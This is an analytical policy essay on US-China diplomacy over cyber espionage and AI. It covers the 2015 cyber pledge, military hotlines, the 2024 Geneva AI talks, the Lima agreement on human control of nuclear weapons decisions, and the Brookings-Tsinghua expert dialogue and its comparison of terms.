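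These figures are the best public evidence, but FireEye could see only what its customers and investigations revealed, so they leave out hackers skilled enough to avoid detection. Its monthly chart shows *active* intrusions, so the line would also fall if companies found and removed old intruders.

### Norm, threat or reorganisation?

One explanation is that the norm worked for a while. Painter said in 2018 that the agreement had affected Chinese behaviour and created a "measurable expectation". But the agreement can't have started the decline in hacking, which had begun a year earlier. Soon after the summit, a writer for War on the Rocks suggested that if Xi meant what he said, Chinese hacking should drop dramatically within weeks, since the army would obey first. Because hacking was already falling, a further drop couldn't show whether Xi was sincere or the earlier trend had continued.

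The timing fits American threats better as the cause. The decline followed the May 2014 indictments within months, and the further drop came as Washington was discussing sanctions. According to MIT Technology Review, some Obama officials also concluded that the threats had worked, while FireEye wrote only that the American measures "may have prompted" a rethink. If the threats worked, trust played little part in the decline. In the game of restraint described earlier, sanctions lower both T and P, the payoffs from carrying on, and a large enough threat makes restraint worthwhile whatever a government expects its rival to do.

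Chinese domestic politics could also explain much of the fall. Xi was centralising control over military hacking and punishing officers who used state resources for their own ends. In December 2015 the army began gathering most of its cyber forces into a new branch, the Strategic Support Force. This reorganisation probably turned them from commercial theft towards preparing for war. By February 2016 CrowdStrike was describing a "mission shift" to civilian agencies but saw no change in China's intentions (Christian Science Monitor). One of two possibilities Segal and Laskai offer is that Beijing always meant to continue and "just intended to stop getting caught".

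The new branch came too late to start the decline, but a move to hackers who were harder to detect would explain what investigators found afterwards. In December 2018 the American and British governments described a campaign by APT10, a group linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The group had broken into companies that run computer systems for other companies, which gave it access to many clients' networks at once. The UK government's *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign* dates the campaign to at least 2016, and Pompeo and Nielsen (2018), in *Joint Statement*, to at least 2014. So some of the most productive hacking was going on while FireEye's monthly count was at its lowest.

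Segal and Laskai also point out that Chinese attacks rose in Southeast Asia in 2015 as they fell in the United States. They take this as a sign that the restraint depended on diplomacy. The rise would be stronger evidence if the Southeast Asian attacks were commercial, but FireEye thought much of the activity it saw in countries around China was traditional political and military spying, which the pledge allowed.

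Threatened sanctions were probably the main reason Beijing negotiated, and reorganisation probably explains much of what happened next. The norm's own effect is hard to isolate and was likely the smallest of the three. Segal and Laskai also suggest that China resumed hacking because the trade war left it little to gain from restraint, which is consistent with the pledge lasting about as long as the incentives to keep it.

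### Why nobody could settle the charge

American officials disagreed about whether China had broken the pledge. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was still hacking companies "in contravention" of the agreement, in a report that helped to justify tariffs (Asia Times). Painter thought the report hadn't shown this. Its only specific example from after 2015 was an indictment of people at Boyusec, a nominally private Chinese company accused of hacking companies including Siemens and Moody's Analytics. Painter wanted proof of "state action", not just of links to the government. That July, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said most people thought the deal was holding.

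By November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he also said attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported. On 20 December the Justice Department charged two members of APT10, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said their activity violated China's commitment (Geller). Secretary of State Pompeo and Homeland Security Secretary Nielsen were more careful, writing the same day that they were "concerned that this activity violates" the commitment. Britain said elements of the Chinese government were not upholding their promises. Chinese officials replied that the accusations came "out of thin air", according to the American Foreign Policy Council.

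To prove a breach, an accuser would have to show that:

- somebody stole commercial information;
- the thieves worked for the Chinese government, or it knowingly supported them;
- the purpose was to give companies an advantage.

Investigators can often establish that a theft took place, and sometimes that a government was linked to it, but its purpose is much harder to establish. FireEye gave the example of navigation technology, which is useful to both an army and a manufacturer, and admitted that it couldn't classify such a theft without seeing where the data ended up. CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) found fairly little evidence of blatant violations of the pledge's exact terms, and suggested that the word "knowingly" may have encouraged China to use hackers it could disown. Kimmel gives a similar explanation for the failure, that neither government trusts the other to judge "intent".

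Disagreement over ethics had little to do with the pledge's weakness. Both governments said publicly that commercial hacking was wrong, and China kept saying so after the United States accused it of such hacking. The pledge banned only theft for commercial advantage, so verifying it meant establishing what a stolen file was for, which was almost impossible. A shared code or closer values would not have helped. A ban on breaking into company networks for any reason would have been easier to police, but neither government wanted to give up spying for national security.

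The agreement still produced some practical cooperation, which didn't require either side to know the other's intentions. In its first year, officials held two rounds of talks on cybercrime, ran joint exercises and, by China's account, had the cybercrime hotline working in August 2016 (Council on Foreign Relations). The EastWest Institute's *The China-U.S. Cyber Spying Deal* (2016) credited the pledge with making cyber issues less political.

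### The Defense Telephone Link

The two governments announced a secure line between their presidents in 1998, and in February 2008 they agreed to add one between their defence ministries, the Defense Telephone Link. In 2015 they expanded the defence link to include video (War on the Rocks). The September summit that produced the cyber pledge that year also produced a new annex on crisis communications.

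In early 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. The Americans said it was there to spy and shot it down. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart over the military telephone link, but Kimmel writes that the Chinese military did not connect the call.

American officials tend to see a military telephone line as a way to stop an accident from turning into a war. If a commander can ask what just happened, he is less likely to assume the worst. The Watch, an American defence journal, calls direct military contact "an imperative confidence-building measure" and cites the line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war.

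Chinese officials and strategists often argue that a hotline makes risky behaviour safer for the side engaging in it. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China, and China would like them to leave. A reliable hotline could make the patrols look less dangerous and so encourage more of them. A Chinese listener might have drawn that conclusion from Obama's news conference, where he announced new channels to reduce the risk of miscalculation and, moments later, said that the United States would continue to "sail, fly, and operate" wherever international law allowed.

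The Chinese argument is sound in principle. If a hotline halved the chance that an encounter would escalate, but patrols doubled because commanders felt safer, the overall danger would stay the same. But nobody has shown that American patrols respond to hotlines this way, and refusing to answer has a drawback once a crisis has begun. The argument also applies poorly to the balloon incident, because the Chinese craft was in American airspace and a conversation would hardly have encouraged more American patrols.

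The refusal looks more like a political decision. China's military had the line but chose not to use it while Washington was publicly accusing China of spying, only months after Beijing had suspended several military dialogues over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The refusal did not involve a disagreement about principles, and better technology would not have prevented it.

Later events support this reading, since contact returned as relations improved. In May 2024 Austin met China's defence minister, Dong Jun, in Singapore, in the first substantive meeting between the two countries' defence chiefs in 18 months. Austin said that calls between commanders would resume "in the coming months" (Teng and Abbugao (2024)). In September 2025 Dong held a secure video call with Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth (*From Pandemic to Purges* (2026)). Two months later, 17 years after the two countries had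 agreed to the telephone link, Hegseth announced that they would set up military-to-military channels and said that relations had "never been better" (Associated Press' *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*).

A military phone line that closes when relations are bad is least likely to work in a crisis. For this reason, *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) called a hotline for AI incidents "of questionable value." Trump and Xi agreed on their AI incident channel two years later.

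## The 2024 Geneva talks and the agreement on nuclear weapons decisions

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, produced no agreement. Contact between the two armed forces was still recovering from the balloon dispute. Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The governments trusted each other little more in November than in May, so something other than greater trust must explain why they reached an agreement in Lima and not in Geneva.

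### Two agendas for one meeting

Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, arranged the Geneva talks when they met in Beijing in April. Martina and Hunnicutt report in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that American officials stressed beforehand that Washington's policies would not be up for negotiation. That ruled out bargaining over the chip restrictions, the subject Beijing cared about most.

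The two governments also announced different agendas. The White House planned to discuss how each side understood and handled the risks of advanced AI, and nobody expected "deliverables" (Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*). China's Foreign Ministry added global governance and "other issues of respective concern" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*, 2024), a category broad enough to include a complaint about chips.

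Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one, according to a translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Japan Times (2024) counted roughly nine officials on each side.

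The choice of leaders suggests that the two governments wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that Beijing put its America desk in charge instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on AI. China seemed to treat the dialogue as it had once treated climate talks, partly as a technical discussion and partly as a way to steady the relationship. The Americans sent specialists in technology and security. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) links the lack of progress to this mix of political and technical delegates and recommends that future delegations pair senior officials with technical experts. The two governments would still have had different aims with better-matched delegations, though the discussion might have gone better.

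Neither government listed anyone from its armed forces, although both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer.

### What each government reported

The talks produced no joint statement. In the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said they had raised concerns over "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (China). They gave no examples, but Geopolitechs guesses that they meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

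The Chinese summary, which appears in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), called for the United Nations to be the "main channel" for governing AI and recorded China's "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's, so the American summary did not mention that chips had come up, and the Chinese summary did not mention that Washington had accused China of misusing AI.

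The two sides objected to each other's conduct, but neither is on record as complaining that the other's AI principles were insincere. Both used the language of such principles: the Americans wanted AI to be "safe, secure, and trustworthy", and the Chinese wanted it to be "beneficial, safe and fair".

### Was runaway AI "academic"?

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, a Los Angeles Times article from May 2026, gives a harsher account of the talks, based on four people who were in Geneva. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The article does not name the four or give their nationality, but they told the story from the American side. Their claim of high hopes is also hard to reconcile with what American officials had said before the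 talks.

No Chinese delegate seems to have given a public account in similar detail. The day after the talks, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cited experts who said that China was open to cooperation and that American "hegemony" was undermining it. Two Chinese scholars, Sun and Zhang (2024), were more positive, calling the meeting a key measure for maintaining communication and controlling risks in *Keeping the genie bottled*. Two years later, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University still described the meeting as a "cautious but meaningful step" in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026).

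Besides asking Washington to loosen its technology limits, the Chinese delegates proposed joint AI research and development projects, according to China-US Focus. The four attendees' account omits this offer. Beijing may have seen it as a fair test of whether the Americans wanted cooperation or only Chinese restraint. Washington was never likely to accept, because joint research could have given China the technology that the export controls were meant to withhold.

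The American and Chinese accounts agree that export controls came up but differ on whether raising them was an evasion. It is also unclear whether the Chinese delegates really thought runaway AI was a theoretical problem. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believed they did. He told the Los Angeles Times that China was less "AGI-pilled" than the United States, meaning less convinced that AI able to match people at any intellectual task was coming soon. Chinese policy focused on using AI in factories and services, where loss of control seemed remote.

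Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that Beijing was uninterested in such AI or unaware of its dangers, since Chinese technologists follow American work closely. If Remler is right, the Chinese delegates may have been playing down a danger they understood to gain leverage in bargaining over chips.

China's 2021 ethical norms had already stated that AI should always be under human control, so an American who heard Chinese officials call loss of control theoretical would have had some reason to doubt the norms. But an expert committee had written them, while the Geneva delegation was run by diplomats who deal with the United States and may have had different priorities.

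### The sentence from Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same wording, except that it uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed". The presidents signed no joint document, and each government included the statement in its own summary of the meeting.

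Han and Yang, two Xinhua reporters in Lima, gave the key phrase in Chinese as 由人类控制核武器使用的决定. Grammatically, it could also mean "the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", but the ministry's English translation rules out that reading.

Neither government's text mentions AI in the sentence itself, so readers have to infer the connection from the rest of the paragraph, which is about AI. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit by adding that humans, "instead of AI", should have control.

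China published two texts that day, and they differ. The second was *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), by the spokesperson of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| What the presidents affirmed | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
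| More international cooperation and "AI for good" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The need to address AI risks and make AI safer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Care and responsibility in developing military AI | Yes | No | Yes |

The ministry posted the fuller version less than four hours after the first, so comparing only the two main readouts would give the misleading impression that Beijing had balked at the lines on safety and military AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested that China showed its reluctance by placing the nuclear line last in the main body of its readout. This is weak evidence, because the line ends a paragraph on AI that happened to come last.

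The White House readout also says that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner. China had used the same phrase about military AI in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The phrase is common in diplomacy, so this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the United States accepted wording from a Chinese ethics code in the same paragraph that records China's agreement to an American nuclear commitment.

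Xi made a new agreement with the United States without showing any new faith in American promises. At the same meeting, according to the main Chinese readout, he warned that if the United States "always says one thing but does another", it would undermine trust between the two countries.

### What the sentence leaves out

The agreement covers one step in a long process. Before a leader can order a nuclear strike, sensors have to detect a threat, analysts have to interpret the data and advisers have to propose responses. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, which leaves several gaps:

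- An AI system may sort satellite and radar data and warn that an attack is under way.
- It may recommend targets or a response, and estimate how long the leader has to choose.
- The sentence doesn't define "human control", so it might cover an official who has three minutes to approve a machine's advice.
- It provides no inspections, reports or penalties.

A president who launched missiles because an AI system had mistaken a flock of birds for an attack would not have broken the agreement, because a human would have made the decision. Lonergan (2026) argues more generally in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI can destabilise relations between nuclear powers even if neither lets a machine decide to launch.

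The Los Angeles Times described the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear "command and control", which is much broader than what the presidents affirmed. Sun considers a total ban of that kind unrealistic, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He would rather add detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks, and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

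Checking compliance would be hard even if the agreement's text were better. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, notes that outsiders can detect missiles and warheads by their signatures, but nobody can count algorithms or easily discover everything an algorithm can do. Verifying the Lima promise would also require inspecting how a government orders a nuclear launch, which any nuclear power would be extremely reluctant to show a rival.

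### Why this agreement was possible

The Geneva talks overlapped with the negotiations that produced the nuclear agreement in Lima. Sullivan writes that the nuclear sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so the work must have begun by the autumn of 2023, well before Geneva. At a briefing in Lima, he noted that the two governments had not had this agreement when Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024)).

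The Geneva dialogue probably deserves less credit for the agreement than AI Safety in China gives it. Sullivan says the talks had no significant results, though the delegates identified areas of risk that needed more work. The United States was also pressing China separately on nuclear weapons decisions. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) mentions that a State Department official had urged China earlier in May to match the commitment the United States made in 2022.

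The narrow subject of the nuclear agreement helped a great deal. Beijing didn't have to believe in runaway AI to agree that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, since even a general who expects AI to remain a useful office tool can hold that view. The delegates in Geneva would have needed a shared view of how likely the risks of advanced AI were before they could agree on them.

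The agreement also required little change. The United States had already made its 2022 commitment, and in October 2024 the Biden administration put a related ban into a national security memorandum, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. China had made no equivalent public promise, but Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

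This rule belongs close to the third row of the game of restraint described earlier, where restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. A government that lets a machine launch its missiles could start a war through a malfunction, and a rival doing the same doesn't reduce that risk. One possible exception is a government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders, which might want a machine that could retaliate without them. China would have more reason to consider this than the United States because it has far fewer warheads. RSIS cites estimates from early 2024 of about 500 for China and 3,708 for the United States. Nothing suggests that Beijing was planning such a system, but China may have given up slightly more than the United States by making the promise.

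The agreement also had a diplomatic downside for China. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, and Sullivan writes that talking to Washington about AI and nuclear security would "open daylight" between Beijing and Moscow.

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". This is an American negotiator's interpretation, but it fits the way the Chinese delegates responded to discussion of safety by bringing up chips. The suspicion is about American motives, so a more convincing American ethics code would do little to remove it. But China had little reason to see the sentence on nuclear weapons as a trap, because it applied equally to both countries, Washington had already accepted it, and it could not slow down any Chinese AI company. That is probably why Chinese suspicion delayed the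 agreement without preventing it.

### A promise neither side wanted to break

A sceptic would answer that an agreement this easy to keep proves almost nothing. Aumann's objection to promises supports the sceptic, because a government that secretly planned to automate its nuclear forces would have made the same promise. The Lima sentence therefore reveals little about either government's plans, and even less about whether they would honour a promise that was hard to keep.

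Sullivan admits the statement may sound like "low-hanging fruit", but insists there is no such thing with the Chinese government. The year of negotiation and the risk of annoying Moscow suggest that Beijing thought it was giving something up by agreeing. Sullivan worked on the agreement and so has an interest in presenting it as difficult to get, though GZERO Media also mentions months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear talks. But a government may negotiate hard even over a statement that barely constrains it, if it fears that the next request will be bigger.

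Sullivan claims that Lima was a "breaking of the seal", after which the two countries could do more on AI, but they held no formal talks on AI risk for the next year and a half. In Lima, Sullivan had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the agreement. He later said that he had urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue but found them not particularly interested. In 2025 both governments declined to support a UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times, shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model revived official interest in 2026.

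The agreement was more useful as a precedent. By May 2026, people in the AI industry were advising the White House to seek narrow deals with Beijing on particular risks, citing the nuclear agreement as the example. In Beijing, Sun was basing proposals on it. Lonergan thinks China's account of the September 2026 summit, which affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control", echoes the agreement. In November, according to Treasury Secretary Bessent, Trump and Xi extended the idea from nuclear weapons to major military decisions.

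## The Brookings-Tsinghua unofficial dialogue since 2019

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It had held 14 rounds by mid-2026 and is the best-documented Track II dialogue on the subject. In April 2024, seven months before Biden and Xi met in Lima, Brookings reported that American and Chinese experts had already agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue shows how far experts can get while their governments distrust each other, but it is much harder to tell whether the governments used any of the experts' work.

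### Who takes part, and on what terms

Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) is the transcript of a public event with members of both teams. In it, Chris Meserole says he helped start the dialogue because he and his colleagues feared an arms race in which each country, unsure of the other's intentions, built up its military AI. They began with only two countries because they believed norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had formed between the superpowers first. Xiao Qian of CISS dates the idea to a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, when people from Brookings approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

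Colin Kahl, who headed Pentagon policy under Biden, has led the American team. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 Chinese members, mostly academics but also two retired senior colonels. It also mentions "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". The teams usually meet in third countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. CISS (2024) counted more than 30 participants in Bali in June 2024, and CISS (2026) more than 40 in Munich in February 2026.

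The members published nothing for the first few years. Meserole thinks this privacy helped people speak freely, as did dinners and side conversations. He also thinks they were lucky to have met in person before the pandemic moved the talks online.

Of the early documents, he most valued the memos in which each team explained how AI systems could fail. An official who thinks the rival doesn't understand these failures will expect it to deploy unsafe systems, and may want to cut corners to keep up. The memos gave both teams an answer to that argument. They fit Sheehan's view that detailed technical knowledge is hard to fake, but they show only what the experts knew, and a general in either country might know or care less about these failures.

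The dialogue also used war games to get past prepared statements. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident, deliberately leaving unclear which country the system belonged to. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Each side also proposed its own scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences between them showed what each side feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, recalled that almost everyone in the games kept returning to the need for a human in the loop.

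### From principles to practice

Another Track II dialogue, in Thailand in May 2024, used a similar exercise to test how useful principles are. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that the Chinese participants liked to begin with broad principles and that the Americans moved them "from principles to practice" (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). In one role-play, an algorithmic error caused a weapon from one invented country to kill a pilot from another. The players saw that if the first country called the death an accident, nobody would believe it without evidence of careful testing beforehand.

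A published principle that weapons must be reliable would not have helped that country, even if the country had sincerely held it. The Americans therefore wanted standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents. Neither government would let the other's investigators in, so each would need a way to show that it had found the cause of an accident and would keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

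Some of the talks were less constructive. The same official recalled a Chinese participant who proposed a "75% safety level" and, when the Americans objected, asked, possibly as a joke, whether that would mean one dead American.

This account of Chinese vagueness comes from the American side, and some Chinese members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have been quite specific. Qi Haotian of Peking University, for example, proposes an AI incident channel in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a volume of essays by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026). Qi would use the channel to find out whether a dangerous anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading, not to settle blame during a crisis. A first message would give the time, the sector affected, signs of faking, the steps taken to contain the problem and how sure the sender was about who caused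 it.

In the same volume, Dong Ting of CISS applies this thinking to fake videos. During the Cuban missile crisis, one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took almost 12 hours to receive and decode. A convincing fake can now spread and anger the public before anyone checks it, so Dong wants the two governments to have a few hours to consult before they respond.

Lu also drew a lesson from cyberspace, where governments wrote rules they could not verify, such as the 2015 pledge against cyber theft. Lu expects technical questions of AI safety to be easier, since nobody wants an AI system that is out of control.

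### What the teams have published

Each team issued its own report in spring 2024. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists several shared understandings: AI weapons should follow international law, humans should oversee them, and humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The CISS report covers risks, terminology, scenarios and approaches to governance, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Perhaps the Chinese members found the subject too sensitive to publish, or considered it less settled than the Americans did. Either way, the American report was the only one of the two that told readers in 2024 about the agreement on nuclear weapons.

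The teams also described their work on definitions differently. CISS wrote that its experts had proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and that the two sides had reached a "joint interpretation" of 25. Brookings said they were only comparing what each country meant by the terms, not looking for shared definitions. The work produced two parallel glossaries. Xiao took encouragement from a joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022, after ten years of discussion.

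CISS has issued three reports on terminology. The first, in 2024, covered weapons, autonomy and human control. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the teams exchanged 20 terms about risk at their Munich meeting that February and that each then defined nine. The third, dated December 2025, covers one term, "loss of control".

Members of both teams have also written together. Melanie Sisson of Brookings set out a way to think about military AI crises, and Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao of CISS published replies alongside it (Sisson, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*). Sisson wanted the two governments to agree first on how to rank the dangers. The usual formula multiplies an event's probability by its seriousness, but nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-powered military crisis. The alternatives are to count the scenarios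 people can foresee, which leaves out the ones they can't, or to begin with the technology closest to deployment.

Sun preferred to combine these methods so that governments would not ignore an immature technology that suddenly improved. Kahl worried more about checking compliance with any resulting agreement, because military and civilian networks may contain the same software and an observer can't easily see whether a drone or satellite uses AI.

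### Three terms compared

Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) relies heavily on Pentagon documents. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) relies heavily on Chinese standards, military reference works and a government working paper. The Chinese definition of loss of control comes from CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The table shortens the definitions.

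| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it | "Unacceptable" if it is lethal, has no human control at any stage, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and learns beyond what humans can predict; "acceptable" if it obeys the laws of war and humans can always intervene |
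| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have tested weapons and proper training | A human confirms the machine's work at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before a strike |
| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | A system does not operate towards the goals humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

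The two sides differ most in how they define autonomous weapons. Americans would call a drone autonomous if it picks its own targets while out of radio contact, even if it returns after two hours and never learns anything new. Under the Chinese definitions, this drone is not "acceptable", because nobody can intervene while it is out of contact, but it is not "unacceptable" either, because it lacks some of the five features that category requires. A treaty that banned only weapons with all five features would be easy to sign, since few armies would want a lethal machine they could not stop, but it would still allow most of the weapons that worry people.

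The two sides' definitions of meaningful human control are much closer, though only the Chinese one specifies when a person must act and only the American one specifies what that person must know. An officer who approved every strike without understanding the targets could therefore satisfy the Chinese definition. Sun, a member of the group that wrote it, later warned that human control is often reduced to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene. Neither definition binds either country's military. CISS notes that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term in China, and the Pentagon's rule instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment".

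The second half of the Chinese definition of loss of control closely matches the American one, but the first half could include an ordinary malfunction. CISS also lists under loss of control the 2025 Chinese safety framework's entry on weapons knowledge, which covers terrorists learning from an AI model how to make weapons. Americans would call that misuse. A Chinese warning about "loss of control" on the new incident channel might therefore mean that a chatbot had helped someone work on a pathogen, while the American recipient thought a system had escaped its operators.

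CISS's work on this term looks a little like norm localization. Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the report, found no established Chinese definition of loss of control in AI and built one from the same framework. Li also suggested adapting two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. The idea kept its core and gained a domestic basis. But it is still a scholar's definition, and it would become a norm only if regulators, companies or officers began to use it.

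Even a precise definition of catastrophic risk can cause problems. The American experts define it as a risk that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population, or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. For China, 20% is about 280 million people, so a pandemic could kill ten million people there and still fall short of the first threshold.

### Interest, trust and sanctions

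David Edelman, an American member of the dialogue, says it takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he and Ryan Hass, who directs the think tank's China centre, say the two governments distrust each other on AI, as on much else, but both still fear an accidental war and want to keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons or hack into computers.

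Other members often talk about trust. Meserole described building "high trust" among the experts, and Xiao said they had largely succeeded. These remarks are compatible with Edelman's if they refer to trust between people who have been meeting for years. A Chinese professor can believe an American colleague is honest and still expect the US government to use AI against China.

Xiao goes further in the reply to Sisson, calling the rebuilding of basic mutual trust "the only viable path forward". The dialogue is evidence against this, at least for small steps, because it has lasted seven years without such trust between the governments. The experts could compare definitions without relying on each other's governments. Xiao may be right about larger steps, such as giving up a weapon, because each side would have to rely on the other to give it up too.

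Members who explain the dialogue's slow progress point to the wider US-China relationship and do not blame the other country's AI principles. Xiao said in 2025 that new sanctions made the meetings more difficult, and Xiao and Zhu wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that discussions from 2019 to 2024 "progressed haltingly". If distrust of ethics codes were a major obstacle, people who had spent years discussing the ethics of AI weapons would probably mention it.

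They do mention a disagreement about the technology. In January 2025 Hass observed that the Chinese members were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), much as Sullivan found Chinese officials to be. Lu did not expect current methods to produce it. Dong attributed the difference partly to Chinese investors, who want products that make money quickly, and partly to philosophy. Xiao added that Chinese scientists disagree fiercely among themselves. This scepticism makes it more believable that the Chinese officials in Geneva were sincere if they called runaway AI an academic concern. The experts still discussed the subject at the Munich round in February 2026, which concentrated on loss of control and on misuse by non-state groups.

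### Did the governments listen?

Kahl said the teams were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed their principle on nuclear weapons. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helped pay for the dialogue, went further and credited the glossary with the endorsement. The timing doesn't support this, because officials had already been negotiating the nuclear statement for most of a year when Brookings published the glossary in August 2024.

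The experts' own agreement is a better candidate, because they reached it before the presidents did. But the United States had already committed to human control in 2022, so the idea need not have come from the dialogue. Kahl had served in the administration that made the commitment and may have brought the idea to the experts. The meetings could still have helped by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the principle. That is plausible, but the participants' public accounts give only the order of events. A memo that reached the negotiators, or testimony from one of them, would be much better evidence.

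A participant in the Thailand talks claimed that without Track II dialogues, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. The participant reasoned that AI is complicated and that officials had to feel comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders. That is sensible, but the participant spoke anonymously and was judging the value of their own work.

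The incident channel of September 2026 is a similar case. Qi had described such a channel in June, and Kahl had earlier suggested standard procedures for communicating when military AI misbehaves. But crisis hotlines are an old idea, and many people outside the dialogue had proposed one for AI.

The experts also failed to get their own governments to prepare properly for the Geneva talks of May 2024, after nearly five years of dialogue. That February, *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI* (Sun and Liu, 2024) had urged the governments to settle the agenda and choose negotiators promptly, and to begin with terminology and each other's policies. Before the talks, Brookings recommended discussing military AI, attacks on infrastructure and dangerous pathogens. The governments still arrived with different agendas, and Hass later called the American handling "shambolic" and "diplomatically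 unprepared".

Information does reach officials. The Americans who went to Thailand met Pentagon staff beforehand and planned to report back, and CISS does research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries. Qi claims that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example. Qi also calls for removing bureaucratic barriers so that military decision-makers will use the results, which suggests the armed forces have made little use of them so far.

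### The case against such talks

Each institution chooses its own team, which makes agreement easier to reach but less informative. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advise organisers to invite people who will engage constructively. That is good advice for running a meeting, but the officials and officers who most need persuading may never come.

Guest and colleagues also expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American ones, which may limit what they can say. The Chinese glossary group included two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, a military institution. If such a participant only repeats the official position, the Americans learn nothing they could not have read at home. But someone with no official connections would have trouble passing on what they heard to their government. Soviet scientists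 at the Pugwash Conferences, the best-known unofficial talks of the Cold War, were also closer to their government than the Americans were. The American team at Brookings has government connections too, since its leader is a former Pentagon official.

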